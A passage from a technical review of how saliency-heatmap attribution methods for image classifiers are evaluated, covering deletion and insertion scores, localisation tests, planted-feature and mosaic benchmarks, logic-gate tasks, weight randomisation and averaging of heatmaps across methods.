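Cohen and colleagues removed random pixels from photographs, leaving most of the content visible to a person, and both a ResNet and a vision transformer changed their predictions. In other examples, the new prediction was absurd, such as a jigsaw puzzle or a fountain. A drop in the target score after deletion can therefore come from the pattern of holes.

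Scores based on removing pixels may favour methods with scattered heatmaps. SmoothGrad came first on all three convolutional networks that Cohen and colleagues tested when pixels were deleted, blurred or replaced with the mean colour. They suspect this is because its highlights are spread across the image, so removing them disturbs the picture more than removing one compact region would. A random heatmap only partly controls for this, because removing its pixels leaves a different pattern of holes. A fairer control would remove pixels at the positions the method highlighted in a different photograph.

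The fill value can also determine whether the deletion and insertion scores conflict. If white replaces black in the three-pixel example, with the classifier and both rankings unchanged, the deletion sums are 2.6 for the Integrated Gradients order and 2.9 for the occlusion order, and the insertion sums are 3.2 and 2.9. Integrated Gradients now scores better on both tests.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested four ways of removing patches on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Two methods filled the patches with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of brightness in the test scans. The third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, hides a patch from the rest of the network. The table gives deletion scores, so lower is better. Gradient attention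 rollout adds gradients to attention rollout, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

| Removal | Random ranking | Grad-CAM | Gradient attention rollout | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.342 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.327 | 0.388 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With a black fill, even a random ranking scores about as well as the best methods. A classifier with no information about a scan would give each of the three classes a probability of about 0.33, so the values near 0.35 suggest that a few black patches placed anywhere ruin the prediction. Attention masking separates the methods from the random ranking much more clearly.

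Poolpol and colleagues present strong evidence that a bad fill for the removed patches can hide real differences between methods. The evidence is weaker for their conclusion that the ranking of methods depends strongly on how patches are removed. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout swap first place, but their scores never differ by more than 0.010 and their confidence intervals overlap. The study used one classifier, with an accuracy of 57 per cent, and 116 test scans.

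Attention masking is probably the best of the four options, but it works only for transformers. Even then, a network trained only on complete images may respond abnormally to missing patches.

### Patch size and circular tests

Patch size affects the results of a faithfulness test, as it does occlusion heatmaps. Removing one pixel barely changes a photograph, while removing a large patch can take away an eye or a wheel. Pixel counts also aren't comparable across datasets. Tomsett and colleagues note that a single pixel covers about 0.1 per cent of a CIFAR-10 photograph, roughly the same share as a 9 by 9 patch in a standard ImageNet photograph.

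In LATEC, occlusion ranked third of 17 methods on photographs and other images by a score that replaces patches. It ranked 12th, 15th and 16th by three scores that delete or insert pixels in small batches. Klein and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity between the patch-based score and occlusion. If both used patches of the same size that did not overlap, the test would repeat the calculation that produced the heatmap. They found that occlusion kept its advantage even when the patch sizes differed.

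Occlusion's perfect score on single pixels is the extreme case. Occlusion attributes to each pixel the drop in the classifier's score when that pixel goes black, and the test correlates attributions with that same drop. The faithfulness score here therefore measures agreement with occlusion, and the 0.53 for Integrated Gradients is the Pearson correlation between its heatmap and occlusion's.

The life-expectancy results from Han and colleagues fit this pattern, since methods with a zero baseline won the test that set features to zero. Such a result can still be useful. A test that covers patches is the right one for the earlier question about a sticker on a road sign, and occlusion rightly wins it, but the choice of question has in effect already determined which method wins.

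A test that measures the model's output for one class can also favour methods that explain that class specifically. Most of the methods that Poolpol and colleagues tested do this, whereas plain attention weights are the same for every class. When they averaged the class-specific heatmaps over all three classes, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random ranking. Much of its advantage over attention heatmaps therefore came from information about the class being tested.

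### Landing on the object

Localisation scores compare a heatmap with a box or outline that a person has drawn around the object, without altering the image. Nishankar and colleagues used two such scores in their August 2026 benchmark, which covers 13 methods, eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The pointing game counts how often the highest point of the heatmap falls inside a box around the object. The energy-based version computes the share of the total attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline.

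| Network | Grad-CAM, peak inside box (chance 0.61) | Grad-CAM, share inside outline (chance 0.18) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 |

On Swin-B, a transformer that computes attention within small windows, Grad-CAM goes from a perfect score to 0.51. The box test is easy because ImageNet objects tend to be large and central, so a random point lands inside the box 61 per cent of the time. Nishankar and colleagues say that almost any compact heatmap centred in the image will pass.

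However, the two columns differ in more than the target's shape, because the first uses only the heatmap's peak and the second uses every pixel. A share of 0.51 is nearly three times the chance level, and a heatmap enlarged from a 7 by 7 grid could hardly follow an outline exactly. The fall from 1.00 to 0.51 shows that the box score exaggerated Grad-CAM's precision, but it doesn't show that half of the explanation is wrong.

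The stricter score also changes the comparison between methods only slightly. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, matches or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by the share inside the outline, compared with four by the box test.

The share of attribution inside an outline also depends on how the heatmap is scaled. Suppose four equal regions have attributions of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and the object fills the first. The object's share is 0.9 out of 2.7, or one third. Rescaling the heatmap to run from 0 to 1, as Nishankar and colleagues do before scoring, changes the values to 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the object's share becomes 100 per cent.

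The main objection to localisation scores is that people draw the outlines around the object, not around the evidence the classifier used. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap that correctly highlights the water gets a low localisation score, and a blob in the middle of the picture gets a high one. Developers often use heatmaps to find this kind of fault, but localisation scores penalise the methods that reveal it. The score is direct evidence about the classifier only when someone knows which pixels it relied on, for example because a researcher planted a feature in the training images.

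In the breast MRI study, all the class-specific methods highlighted the lesion in a malignant scan, but their faithfulness scores differed substantially. Grad-CAM produced the most diffuse heatmap of these methods, yet it was one of the two best methods on deletion.

### From one network to another

Evidence is mixed on whether a developer can skip this testing and use the top method from a published benchmark. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by the pointing game on each of their eight networks and found an average rank correlation of 0.35 between networks. The correlation was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which replaces ordinary attention with a linear form that needs less computation. But Klein and colleagues found that most rankings in LATEC changed little between two convolutional networks and a transformer.

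The two results are more compatible than they seem, because Klein and colleagues name Grad-CAM and its relatives as one of the main exceptions. Without Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, the average correlation in Nishankar and colleagues' published pointing-game scores is about 0.60, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87. A few methods therefore cause much of the instability. Close scores add to it, since eight of the eleven methods that work on ResNet-50 score at least 0.92 there, and tiny differences decide their order.

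Nishankar and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT because linear attention lets every position in the last layer draw on the whole image. They found that the strength of the final features varied much less across the image than in Swin-B, so the peak of the heatmap tends to miss the object. Grad-CAM++ also fails on the standard vision transformer, scoring 0.49 on the pointing game. It divides by a quantity that can come close to zero when all patches interact, which magnifies noise.

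Faithfulness correlation did not distinguish between the methods. Their average scores ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and a statistical test found no consistent order across the eight networks (p = 0.57). The settings probably explain much of this. For each image, the program removed 20 random sets of 224 pixels, each covering less than half a per cent of the picture, and removing so few scattered pixels barely changes what the picture shows. With only 20 sets, correlations between two unrelated quantities would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, close to the observed spread of 0.22 to 0.25 across images.

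The result is therefore a warning about a common configuration, as Nishankar and colleagues say, not proof that the score can never work. Another of their scores, computed by removing pixels in order of rank, did show differences, but these varied with the network. Grad-CAM scored 0.229 on ResNet-50 and −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

### Painting in another object

Cohen and colleagues try to solve the problem of strange images with a generative model. Their program reduces the heatmap to patches, masks the top 10 to 50 per cent of them, and uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to fill the gaps with features of the classifier's second-ranked class. If the photograph shows a cat and the second-ranked class is "dog", the generator adds dog features where the heatmap was brightest. The heatmap gets credit only if the classifier now predicts "dog", so a change to another class, such as "jigsaw puzzle",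 counts as failure.

The credit is weighted by

$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup M)|}{|T'|} ,$$

where M is the repainted area, and T and T′ are the top pixels for the second class according to the tested method, before and after repainting. The weight is meant to confirm that the new pixels caused the change.

This produces much more natural images, and it separated real heatmaps from random ones better than the older fills did. On the convolutional networks, it also changed the top-ranked method from SmoothGrad to Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method with smoother heatmaps.

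The new test has its own bias, so that reversal doesn't show that Grad-CAM is more faithful. Cohen and colleagues use patches because the generator handles isolated pixels badly, so a heatmap with one compact region is easier for it to handle. Painting a dog over the whole cat will usually change the prediction, whichever part of the cat the classifier relied on. The score may therefore reward heatmaps for covering the object, as localisation scores do.

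The weight is another weakness because it depends on the heatmaps being tested. If a method ignored the classifier and always highlighted the middle of the picture, its top pixels would be the same before and after repainting, so T′ = T and the weight would be 1, the maximum. Because many objects are central, repainting the middle would often change the class too, so this useless method could score highly. Cohen and colleagues also leave out images whose second class Stable Diffusion cannot draw reliably, so the results apply only to classes it can draw reliably. Infilling is a valuable check on results from crude fills, but it replaces their assumptions with different ones.

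### Using many scores

Klein and colleagues respond to conflicting scores by using as many as possible. They rank the methods separately on each score, then report the mean, median and standard deviation of each method's ranks. Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines, ranked near the top for both faithfulness and stability. They recommend it as a starting point, though no method ranked high on every criterion and every kind of data.

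Ranking the methods on each score and then averaging the ranks prevents a score with a large numerical range from dominating the others. But deletion, insertion and pixel flipping all change pixels step by step and tend to rank methods similarly, so including all three gives that kind of test extra weight. A different selection of scores could put a different method first overall. All the methods in LATEC return only positive attributions, so the benchmark provides little information about whether a method correctly identifies evidence against a class.

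Adding scores for other qualities, such as stability, can make the average harder to interpret, because a heatmap that never changed would be perfectly stable but uninformative. In Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark, attention rollout had the most stable heatmaps on the standard vision transformer. Those heatmaps were also nearly flat, and their peaks landed inside the object's box 64 per cent of the time, about as often as random points.

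Gevaert and colleagues suggest selecting scores instead of averaging all of them. A developer first runs a small pilot study on the classifier, then keeps the scores that rank methods consistently and don't duplicate one another. In their ImageNet example, they used 64 images and dropped every score whose alpha, a measure of this consistency, was below 0.3. This removes noisy scores but can keep consistent ones that are inaccurate. For example, a score that always put the smoothest heatmap first would have an alpha of 1. In Tomsett and colleagues' experiment, including the edge detector usually raised alpha, because the scores ranked it more consistently than they ranked the real attribution methods.

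Reporting the spread of a method's ranks across scores is the more useful half of Klein and colleagues' proposal. If a method ranks first on some scores and last on others, a developer knows that the choice of test matters and can look for the test closest to the intended use. A small spread can mislead, because scores that share a fill value or patch size can all be wrong in the same way.

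## What do tests with a known answer show?

Faithfulness scores have no ground truth to match, so researchers have built tests where they know at least part of the answer. Some change the training data so that a classifier can succeed only by using a feature they planted. Others compose images from pieces whose relevance they know. Researchers can also replace a network's learned weights with random ones, after which a valid heatmap must change.

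### Planted features and shuffled labels

Planting a feature in the images is not enough to create a known answer, because the classifier may not use it. If many scans of cancer patients carry a timestamp, a network could learn to rely on the timestamp, but it could also learn the signs of disease instead. In that case, a heatmap that doesn't highlight the timestamp would be right.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, solved this problem by making the original evidence useless. They kept the label of each photograph of two similar bird species with probability r and swapped it otherwise. They then altered every photograph with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, and left the others alone. A classifier that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. With r = 0.5,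 a network with 95 per cent accuracy must be using the alteration.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, each with one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, or a change in brightness or hue. About 70 per cent of the networks exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For these, Zhou and colleagues measured how much of the attribution fell in the altered region F:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|} .$$

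They used the same region for unaltered photographs, because a missing watermark also reveals the label.

The share of attribution inside the region should be close to 100 per cent, but none of the five methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 per cent. A random heatmap would score 40 per cent, because the regions covered 40 per cent of the image on average. SHAP therefore gave a pixel inside the region about 3.3 times as much attribution as a pixel outside it.

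The results also depended on the alteration. Methods often found a watermark more easily than its absence, probably in part because masking can hide a watermark but cannot easily create one. SHAP's share also rose with the watermark's visibility, so SHAP worked worst on faint artefacts, which a developer is least likely to notice without help.

Part of the missing 31 per cent could reflect the real influence of other pixels. Suppose the score is 4w + b, where w is 1 with the watermark and −1 without it, and b depends on the bird and lies between −1 and 1. The watermark always decides the sign of the score, so accuracy is 100 per cent, but the bird still changes the score's size. If w and b are both 1, the watermark contributes 4 of the 5 points, so a heatmap that gives it 80 per cent of the attribution is correct. High accuracy guarantees that the planted feature determines the decision,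 but other pixels can still affect the target score.

When r is above 0.5, the bird is informative as well, and no single share is correct. Zhou and colleagues derived a range from Shapley values for accuracy. For a perfect classifier, accuracy is 0.5 with no features, 1 with the alteration, and at most r with the bird alone. Averaged over the two orders of adding them, the alteration contributes at least

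$$\tfrac12 \big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - r)\big] = \tfrac12 (1.5 - r)$$

of a total gain of 0.5, which is a share of at least 1.5 − r. For r = 0.8, that is 70 per cent. SHAP's share fell as r rose for watermarks, as expected, but not for the other alterations. This is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because SHAP divides up the score of one image, not accuracy over a dataset.

### Mosaics and invented birds

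*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* uses a mosaic test that needs no special training. Each mosaic is a two-by-two grid with two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. Precision is the share of positive attribution that falls on the target class's photographs, so an even heatmap scores 0.5.

On 10,000 ImageNet mosaics, LIME had the highest mean precision on ResNet-50 but ranked fifth on VGG11, where Grad-CAM ranked first. Integrated Gradients scored close to chance on most measures. The study recommends relevance propagation and SHAP, partly because of how they distributed negative attributions.

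The test separates methods fairly consistently from one image to the next. Krippendorff's alpha for precision was 0.71 on ResNet-50 and 0.56 on VGG11, compared with a maximum of 0.48 for the faithfulness scores that Tomsett and colleagues examined on other images and methods. Alpha fell to 0.25 and 0.14 for mosaics of two similar breeds of mountain dog. This drop is expected, because a photograph of one breed contains real evidence for the other.

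The known answer is also not fully certain. ResNet-50 predicted the target class for only 63 per cent of the ImageNet mosaics, and VGG11 for 35 per cent, so a low precision could result from the network's errors rather than the attribution method's. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) avoided this problem by giving each photograph its own classifier head, so that the other photographs could not influence its score. Even then, a mosaic cannot show whether a method found the right part of a photograph, because a heatmap with a single bright pixel anywhere in the correct photograph has perfect precision.

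*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests smaller parts. Its program draws 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. The program can redraw a bird without its beak, and the change in the classifier's score shows how much the beak contributed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a bird without a beak is within the training distribution.

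Two of their scores are especially useful for comparing methods. For part deletion, they add up the attributions within each part and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the drops in the target score when each part is removed, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For the class test, they choose two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture. The heatmap for each species should be stronger on the parts that species shares with the bird. Chance is 0.5 for both scores.

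| Method | Part deletion: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Class test: VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Of these four methods, Grad-CAM does best at part deletion on VGG16, Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and RISE on the vision transformer. The lead on ResNet-50 is only about as large as the difference between two training runs. Results are clearer on the class test, where Integrated Gradients does well on all three networks, while Grad-CAM drops to chance on the transformer.

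LIME's overall score of about 0.3 is misleading. Hesse and colleagues used a version of LIME that only marks pixels as important or unimportant, so they could not compute two of the scores that go into it and entered zeros. On the other tests, which check whether a heatmap finds the important parts, LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91.

Part deletion is a form of occlusion with a much better fill. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the model processes each part separately. But the parts are probably redundant. There are 216 combinations of tail, wings and beak for only 50 species, so those three parts alone would identify a species about 80 per cent of the time. Redundancy made occlusion and exact Shapley values rank the three pixels differently. If those pixels were bird parts, even exact Shapley values would have a rank correlation of 0.5 with the drops in score, and would get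 0.75 on this test.

### Adding up a noisy heatmap

Integrated Gradients does well on the birds but close to chance on the mosaics, even though both studies used a ResNet-50. One likely reason is how the researchers added up the attributions.

Suppose the pixels in the relevant half of an image alternate between 1.1 and −0.9, and those in the irrelevant half alternate between 1 and −1.

| Way of adding up | Relevant half, per pair of pixels | Irrelevant half, per pair | Relevant share |
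|---|---|---|---|
| Signed values, as for the birds | 0.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Positive values only, as for mosaic precision | 1.1 | 1 | 52% |
| Absolute values, as for the planted alterations | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The same heatmap scores perfectly in the first row and no better than chance in the last. Noise cancels in signed sums but accumulates in the other two. Hesse and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they took absolute values of the Integrated Gradients attributions, the class-test score fell from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50 and from 0.91 to 0.74 on the transformer. The networks and images also differ between the studies, so this may not be the whole explanation.

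### Logic gates

*Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (Schwenke and Atzmueller, 2025) used short rows of symbols instead of images, which made the task simple enough to check completely. The label depends on AND, OR and XOR gates (XOR is true when exactly one input is true), and some inputs never affect it. About three quarters of the networks reached 100 per cent accuracy.

A heatmap fails the main test if an input needed for the label scores below the highest-scoring irrelevant input. Average failure rates over the two classes, among networks with perfect accuracy, were 26 per cent for Integrated Gradients, 32 for DeepLIFT, 45 for KernelSHAP, 46 for Grad-CAM and 50 for Grad-CAM++. No method was reliable for every kind of gate.

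Logic gates with only two inputs show that some failures are unavoidable. Suppose both inputs are 1, the baseline is 0, and the score is 1 for true and 0 for false.

| Gate | Score | Occlusion | Exact Shapley values | Interaction of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| OR | 1 | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| XOR | 0 | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | −2 |

Both methods would give an irrelevant third input a score of 0. Occlusion therefore cannot distinguish the OR gate's inputs from an irrelevant one, and Shapley values cannot distinguish the XOR gate's inputs from one. Shapley values are also the same for AND and OR, although AND needs both inputs and OR needs only one. The interaction is different for each of the three gates, which supports Schwenke and Atzmueller's argument for scoring pairs of inputs as well as single ones.

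Other failures may come from the networks rather than the heatmaps. A network can give every correct label even if an irrelevant input slightly changes its score, and Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge that their test would count this against the heatmap. The test is also strict, because a needed input must have a higher heatmap value than the highest of several irrelevant ones.

The method with the best average rank over several scores depended on which gates the task used. Integrated Gradients ranked first when the task used only AND gates or a mixture of AND and OR. Feature permutation, which swaps in values from other examples, ranked first for XOR alone, and attention weights ranked first when all three gates were present. Schwenke and Atzmueller suspect that recognising objects in photographs mostly involves AND and OR, which would favour Integrated Gradients, but they did not test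 this on images.

### A watermark that carries no information

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures from one class of a horse-and-car dataset. The watermark was more common in that class, and this became a well-known example of a heatmap exposing a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark even if the classifier had not used it as a shortcut.

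Researchers trained convolutional networks to tell cats from dogs in three settings. A translucent watermark appeared on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the confounded setting, on half of each in the balanced setting, and on no training images in the third. They compared heatmaps for the same test images with and without the watermark, using Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a relative of Expected Gradients), deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two forms of relevance propagation.

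The confounded networks relied on the watermark. The chance that they scored a random dog above a random cat fell from 92 to 79 per cent when the watermark was no longer correlated with dogs. For the balanced networks, it stayed at 89 per cent.

The heatmaps hardly reflected this difference. In all three settings, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the average attribution when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45 to 67 per cent of the variation in this measure, depending on the method. Whether training was confounded or balanced explained at most 3 per cent. An edge detector that ignored the network also highlighted the watermark.

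Recoding the colours, so that bright pixels had small values instead of large ones, changed the results although the pictures looked the same. Gradient SHAP and epsilon-rule relevance propagation now gave the area less attribution when it contained the watermark. Both methods depend on the size of the pixel values, either directly or through a baseline. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark, which suggests that they respond more to edges.

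Highlighting a watermark is not always a mistake, because a network can use a pixel that carries no information about the class. Suppose pixel A contains the animal plus the watermark, pixel B contains only the watermark, and the network computes A − B to remove the watermark. If the animal contributes 1 and the watermark 3, the pixels are 4 and 3, and gradient times input assigns 4 to A and −3 to B. Clark and colleagues considered this explanation, but it did not fit their results. It predicts more attribution to the watermark in balanced networks than in networks that never saw a watermark during training, but they found less.

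A more serious limitation is that the study used absolute values. The watermark's pixels should mostly push the score in the same direction in a confounded network, but their effects could cancel in a balanced one. Absolute values could hide that difference, as with the noisy heatmap above. The study therefore shows that a bright area in an unsigned heatmap is poor evidence of a shortcut, but signed totals might distinguish the networks better.

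### Random weights

The weight-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, does not require knowing where in the image the relevant features are. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, and a heatmap that stays the same cannot explain what the network learned. Judged by the rank correlation between heatmaps before and after randomisation, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM (the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM) failed. The heatmaps from the two failing methods stayed almost the same however many layers were randomised, which is consistent with the proof that some backward rules lose information from later layers.

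Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The heatmaps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM differed substantially from those for networks trained on the true labels. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, mostly the signs changed, and the outline of a handwritten digit remained visible.

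Later work showed that passing this test is weaker evidence that a method is right than it had seemed. Binder and colleagues showed that noise lowers the measured similarity between heatmaps, which helps noisy methods pass. A program that drew a random heatmap for each network would pass perfectly. The result also depends on the similarity measure. Measured by SSIM, Grad-CAM's heatmaps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation, which failed the test.

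A failed test also does not prove that a method is generally insensitive to the weights, according to an argument by Yona and Greenfeld (2021) that Chaszczewicz (2023) summarises in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* The structure of the network and the task may produce a plausible heatmap whatever the weights are. For a white digit on a black background, for example, gradient times input assigns zero to every black pixel, so the outline of the digit remains however the weights change.

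The test is still useful for ruling out guided backpropagation as a debugging tool, since the theory supports the same conclusion. It cannot show which method is right when the gradient and Grad-CAM disagree, because both pass.

### No consistent winner

| Test | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted alterations | Not tested | Best of five, 69% in the region | Not consistently near 100% |
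| ImageNet mosaics | Near chance on most scores | Recommended | Best precision on VGG11 |
| Invented birds, class test | 0.91 to 0.98 | Not tested | 0.48 to 0.93 |
| Logic gates, failures | 26% | 45% | 46% |
| Watermarks, confounded or balanced | Hardly any difference | Hardly any difference | Not tested |
| Random weights | Passes only with signs | Not tested | Passes by rank correlation |

SHAP has the best record on photographs with a known answer, but that record comes from only a few studies and several different programs. The mosaic study ran KernelSHAP on 64 superpixels with 1,500 samples, compared with 10 samples in the LATEC benchmark, where it scored badly. A developer who chose SHAP because of the mosaic results would need to use similar settings to expect similar heatmaps.

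### From planted features to ordinary classifiers

Planted features tend to be easy to see. Clark and colleagues warn that a conspicuous feature, such as an artificial lesion in a medical scan, can make attribution methods look better than they are, because many of them highlight sharp edges and bright areas anyway. They recommend planting features that match the brightness and texture of their surroundings. An edge detector is a useful control. If it finds the planted feature as well as an attribution method does, the method's success is weak evidence that it explains the network.

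A planted feature can also fail to provide ground truth if the network can classify the images from other evidence. Zhou and colleagues re-examined an earlier dataset in which the background always matched the animal, a dog or a bird. Its creators had assumed that a correct heatmap should highlight only the background. But a network trained on the dataset was highly accurate when shown the background alone, the animal alone or both, so nobody could tell which it used for a complete photograph.

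Shuffling the labels removes this uncertainty but creates an unusual network. It has learned to detect one artefact, and its training did not reward learning anything about birds. An ordinary classifier combines many partly redundant pieces of evidence. Redundancy and interaction between features cause much of the disagreement between methods, so a test with only one useful feature leaves out some of the hardest cases.

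Results may not carry over to another network either. Hesse and colleagues tested three networks on the same birds, and the methods still ranked differently from one network to the next. They recommend combining their dataset with tests on natural images. Zhou and colleagues suggest a dry run, in which developers first train a model that must use a known feature and check whether their chosen methods find it. A dry run is more informative when a method fails. If a method misses a bold watermark that decides every prediction, a developer has little reason to trust it with a faint one, but a method that finds the bold watermark may still miss the faint one.

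## Does combining conflicting heatmaps help?

No attribution method scored best on every test with a known answer, so a developer might run several and combine their heatmaps. The combined heatmap usually scores better than a typical heatmap in the group, but often no better than the best one. Agreement between methods is evidence that they are right only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake.

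### The argument for averaging

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, assume that each prediction has a correct heatmap e*, which J methods estimate with some error. They scale each heatmap e_j so that its values sum to 1, take the average ē, and show that

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|e_j - e^*\|^2 = \|\bar e - e^*\|^2 + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j \|e_j - \bar e\|^2 .$$

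The methods' mean squared error equals the squared error of their average heatmap plus the spread of the methods' heatmaps around that average. The spread cannot be negative, so the average heatmap's squared error is at most the methods' mean squared error.

An averaged heatmap can still be less accurate than the best single method. If the correct attribution for a pixel is 1 and three methods give 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2. Its squared error is 1, which is lower than the methods' mean squared error of 3, but two of the methods have no error at all. The formula relating these errors follows from algebra alone and holds for any reference heatmap e*, even a random picture, so it is not evidence that a correct heatmap exists.

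Averaging helps most when errors are independent, because some methods are then too high where others are too low. Suppose each method's error at a pixel has a shared part b and an individual part with variance σ², and the individual parts of any two methods have correlation ρ. The expected squared error of the average is

$$b^2 + \sigma^2\Big(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{J}\Big) .$$

Averaging ten independent methods with no shared error cuts the expected squared error to a tenth of a single method's. If the methods' errors have a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 55 per cent, and adding more methods cannot bring it below 50 per cent. Averaging does not reduce the shared part, b². Many attribution methods are closely related mathematically, so shared errors are likely.

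The argument also assumes that all the methods estimate the same quantity. For pixel 3 of the three-pixel image, the gradient is 0.6, which is the rate at which the score changes, and Integrated Gradients gives 0.3, which is the amount the pixel contributed. Their average, 0.45, is neither of these. Rieger and Hansen treat the spread between methods as uncertainty about the explanation, but both of these values are exact and differ because they measure different quantities.

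### Averages in practice

Rieger and Hansen averaged the heatmaps from the gradient, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients on five ImageNet networks. They scored heatmaps by how fast the output fell as they removed the highest-ranked superpixels. The average beat the best single method by 0.5 to 3.3 points on four networks and tied with it on ResNet-50. Most methods scored between 70 and 87.

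A later test had the opposite result. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) scored heatmaps by infidelity. This is the mean squared difference between the change in output predicted from the heatmap when an image is altered and the actual change, so lower is better. Plain averaging of seven methods did worse than the best single method on all five networks, though the gap was small on three. On the vision transformer DeiT, Grad-CAM scored 0.385 and SmoothGrad 0.392, but the averaged heatmap scored 0.449 because it included five weaker methods.

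The choice of which methods to average can matter more than the averaging itself. In *A simple defense against adversarial attacks on heatmap explanations* (2020), Rieger and Hansen compared heatmaps with the regions that people had marked as important in 90 photographs. The average of the two best methods, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.70 with the marked regions, depending on the network. The average of all the methods scored 0.63 to 0.66. But they picked the two best methods after seeing the scores, and the regions people consider important may differ from those the network used.

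The same paper has better evidence that averaging makes heatmaps harder to manipulate. An attacker can make invisible changes to a photograph so that its heatmap resembles a chosen target. On 100 images, such attacks raised the correlation with the target by 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods, but by only 0.54 for an average of three methods, even though the attacker knew which three were used. This shows that the average is more stable, but it doesn't show that the original heatmap was right.

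Rieger and Hansen also tried dividing the average at each pixel by the standard deviation across methods plus a constant, which reduces the importance of pixels where the methods disagree. They set the constant to ten times the mean standard deviation, so a pixel with twice the usual disagreement ends up only about 8 per cent lower than a typical pixel with the same average. This probably explains why this version and the plain average scored within half a point of each other on every ImageNet network.

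Multiplying heatmaps penalises disagreement heavily, because a region disappears if either method misses it. *Fusion-CAM* (2026) lists suppressing relevant regions as one weakness of earlier ensembles.

Scaling can change the result too. Hryniewska-Guzik, Sawicki and Biecek (2024), in *NormEnsembleXAI*, warn that subtracting the mean before combining heatmaps can reverse the sign of an attribution. Subtracting the mean of 0.433 from the Integrated Gradients heatmap (0.571, 0.429, 0.3) makes pixels 2 and 3 negative, although both raised the classifier's score. In their experiment with 12 methods on a ResNet-18, the averaged heatmaps scored 0.79 on the pointing game, compared with a mean of 0.72 for the individual methods. This doesn't show whether the ensemble beat the best single method.

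### Weighting by quality

A developer can give more weight to methods that score well instead of weighting all methods equally. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, choose weights that make the combined explanation change as little as possible when the input changes slightly. They prove that the instability of a weighted average of two methods is at most the weighted average of their instabilities. Minimising this bound puts all the weight on the more stable method, which means choosing one method instead of combining two. However, a mixture that uses both methods can be more stable than the bound guarantees. For example, if a small change to the image raises a pixel's attribution by 0.1 under one method and lowers it by 0.1 under the other, the equally weighted average does not change.

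Decker and colleagues calculated separate weights for each image by minimising infidelity, instability or both. They used 50 random alterations to choose the weights and 200 new ones to test them. Weights chosen to minimise infidelity beat each individual method on all five networks, and on ResNet-18 the advantage held when the test used a different fill value.

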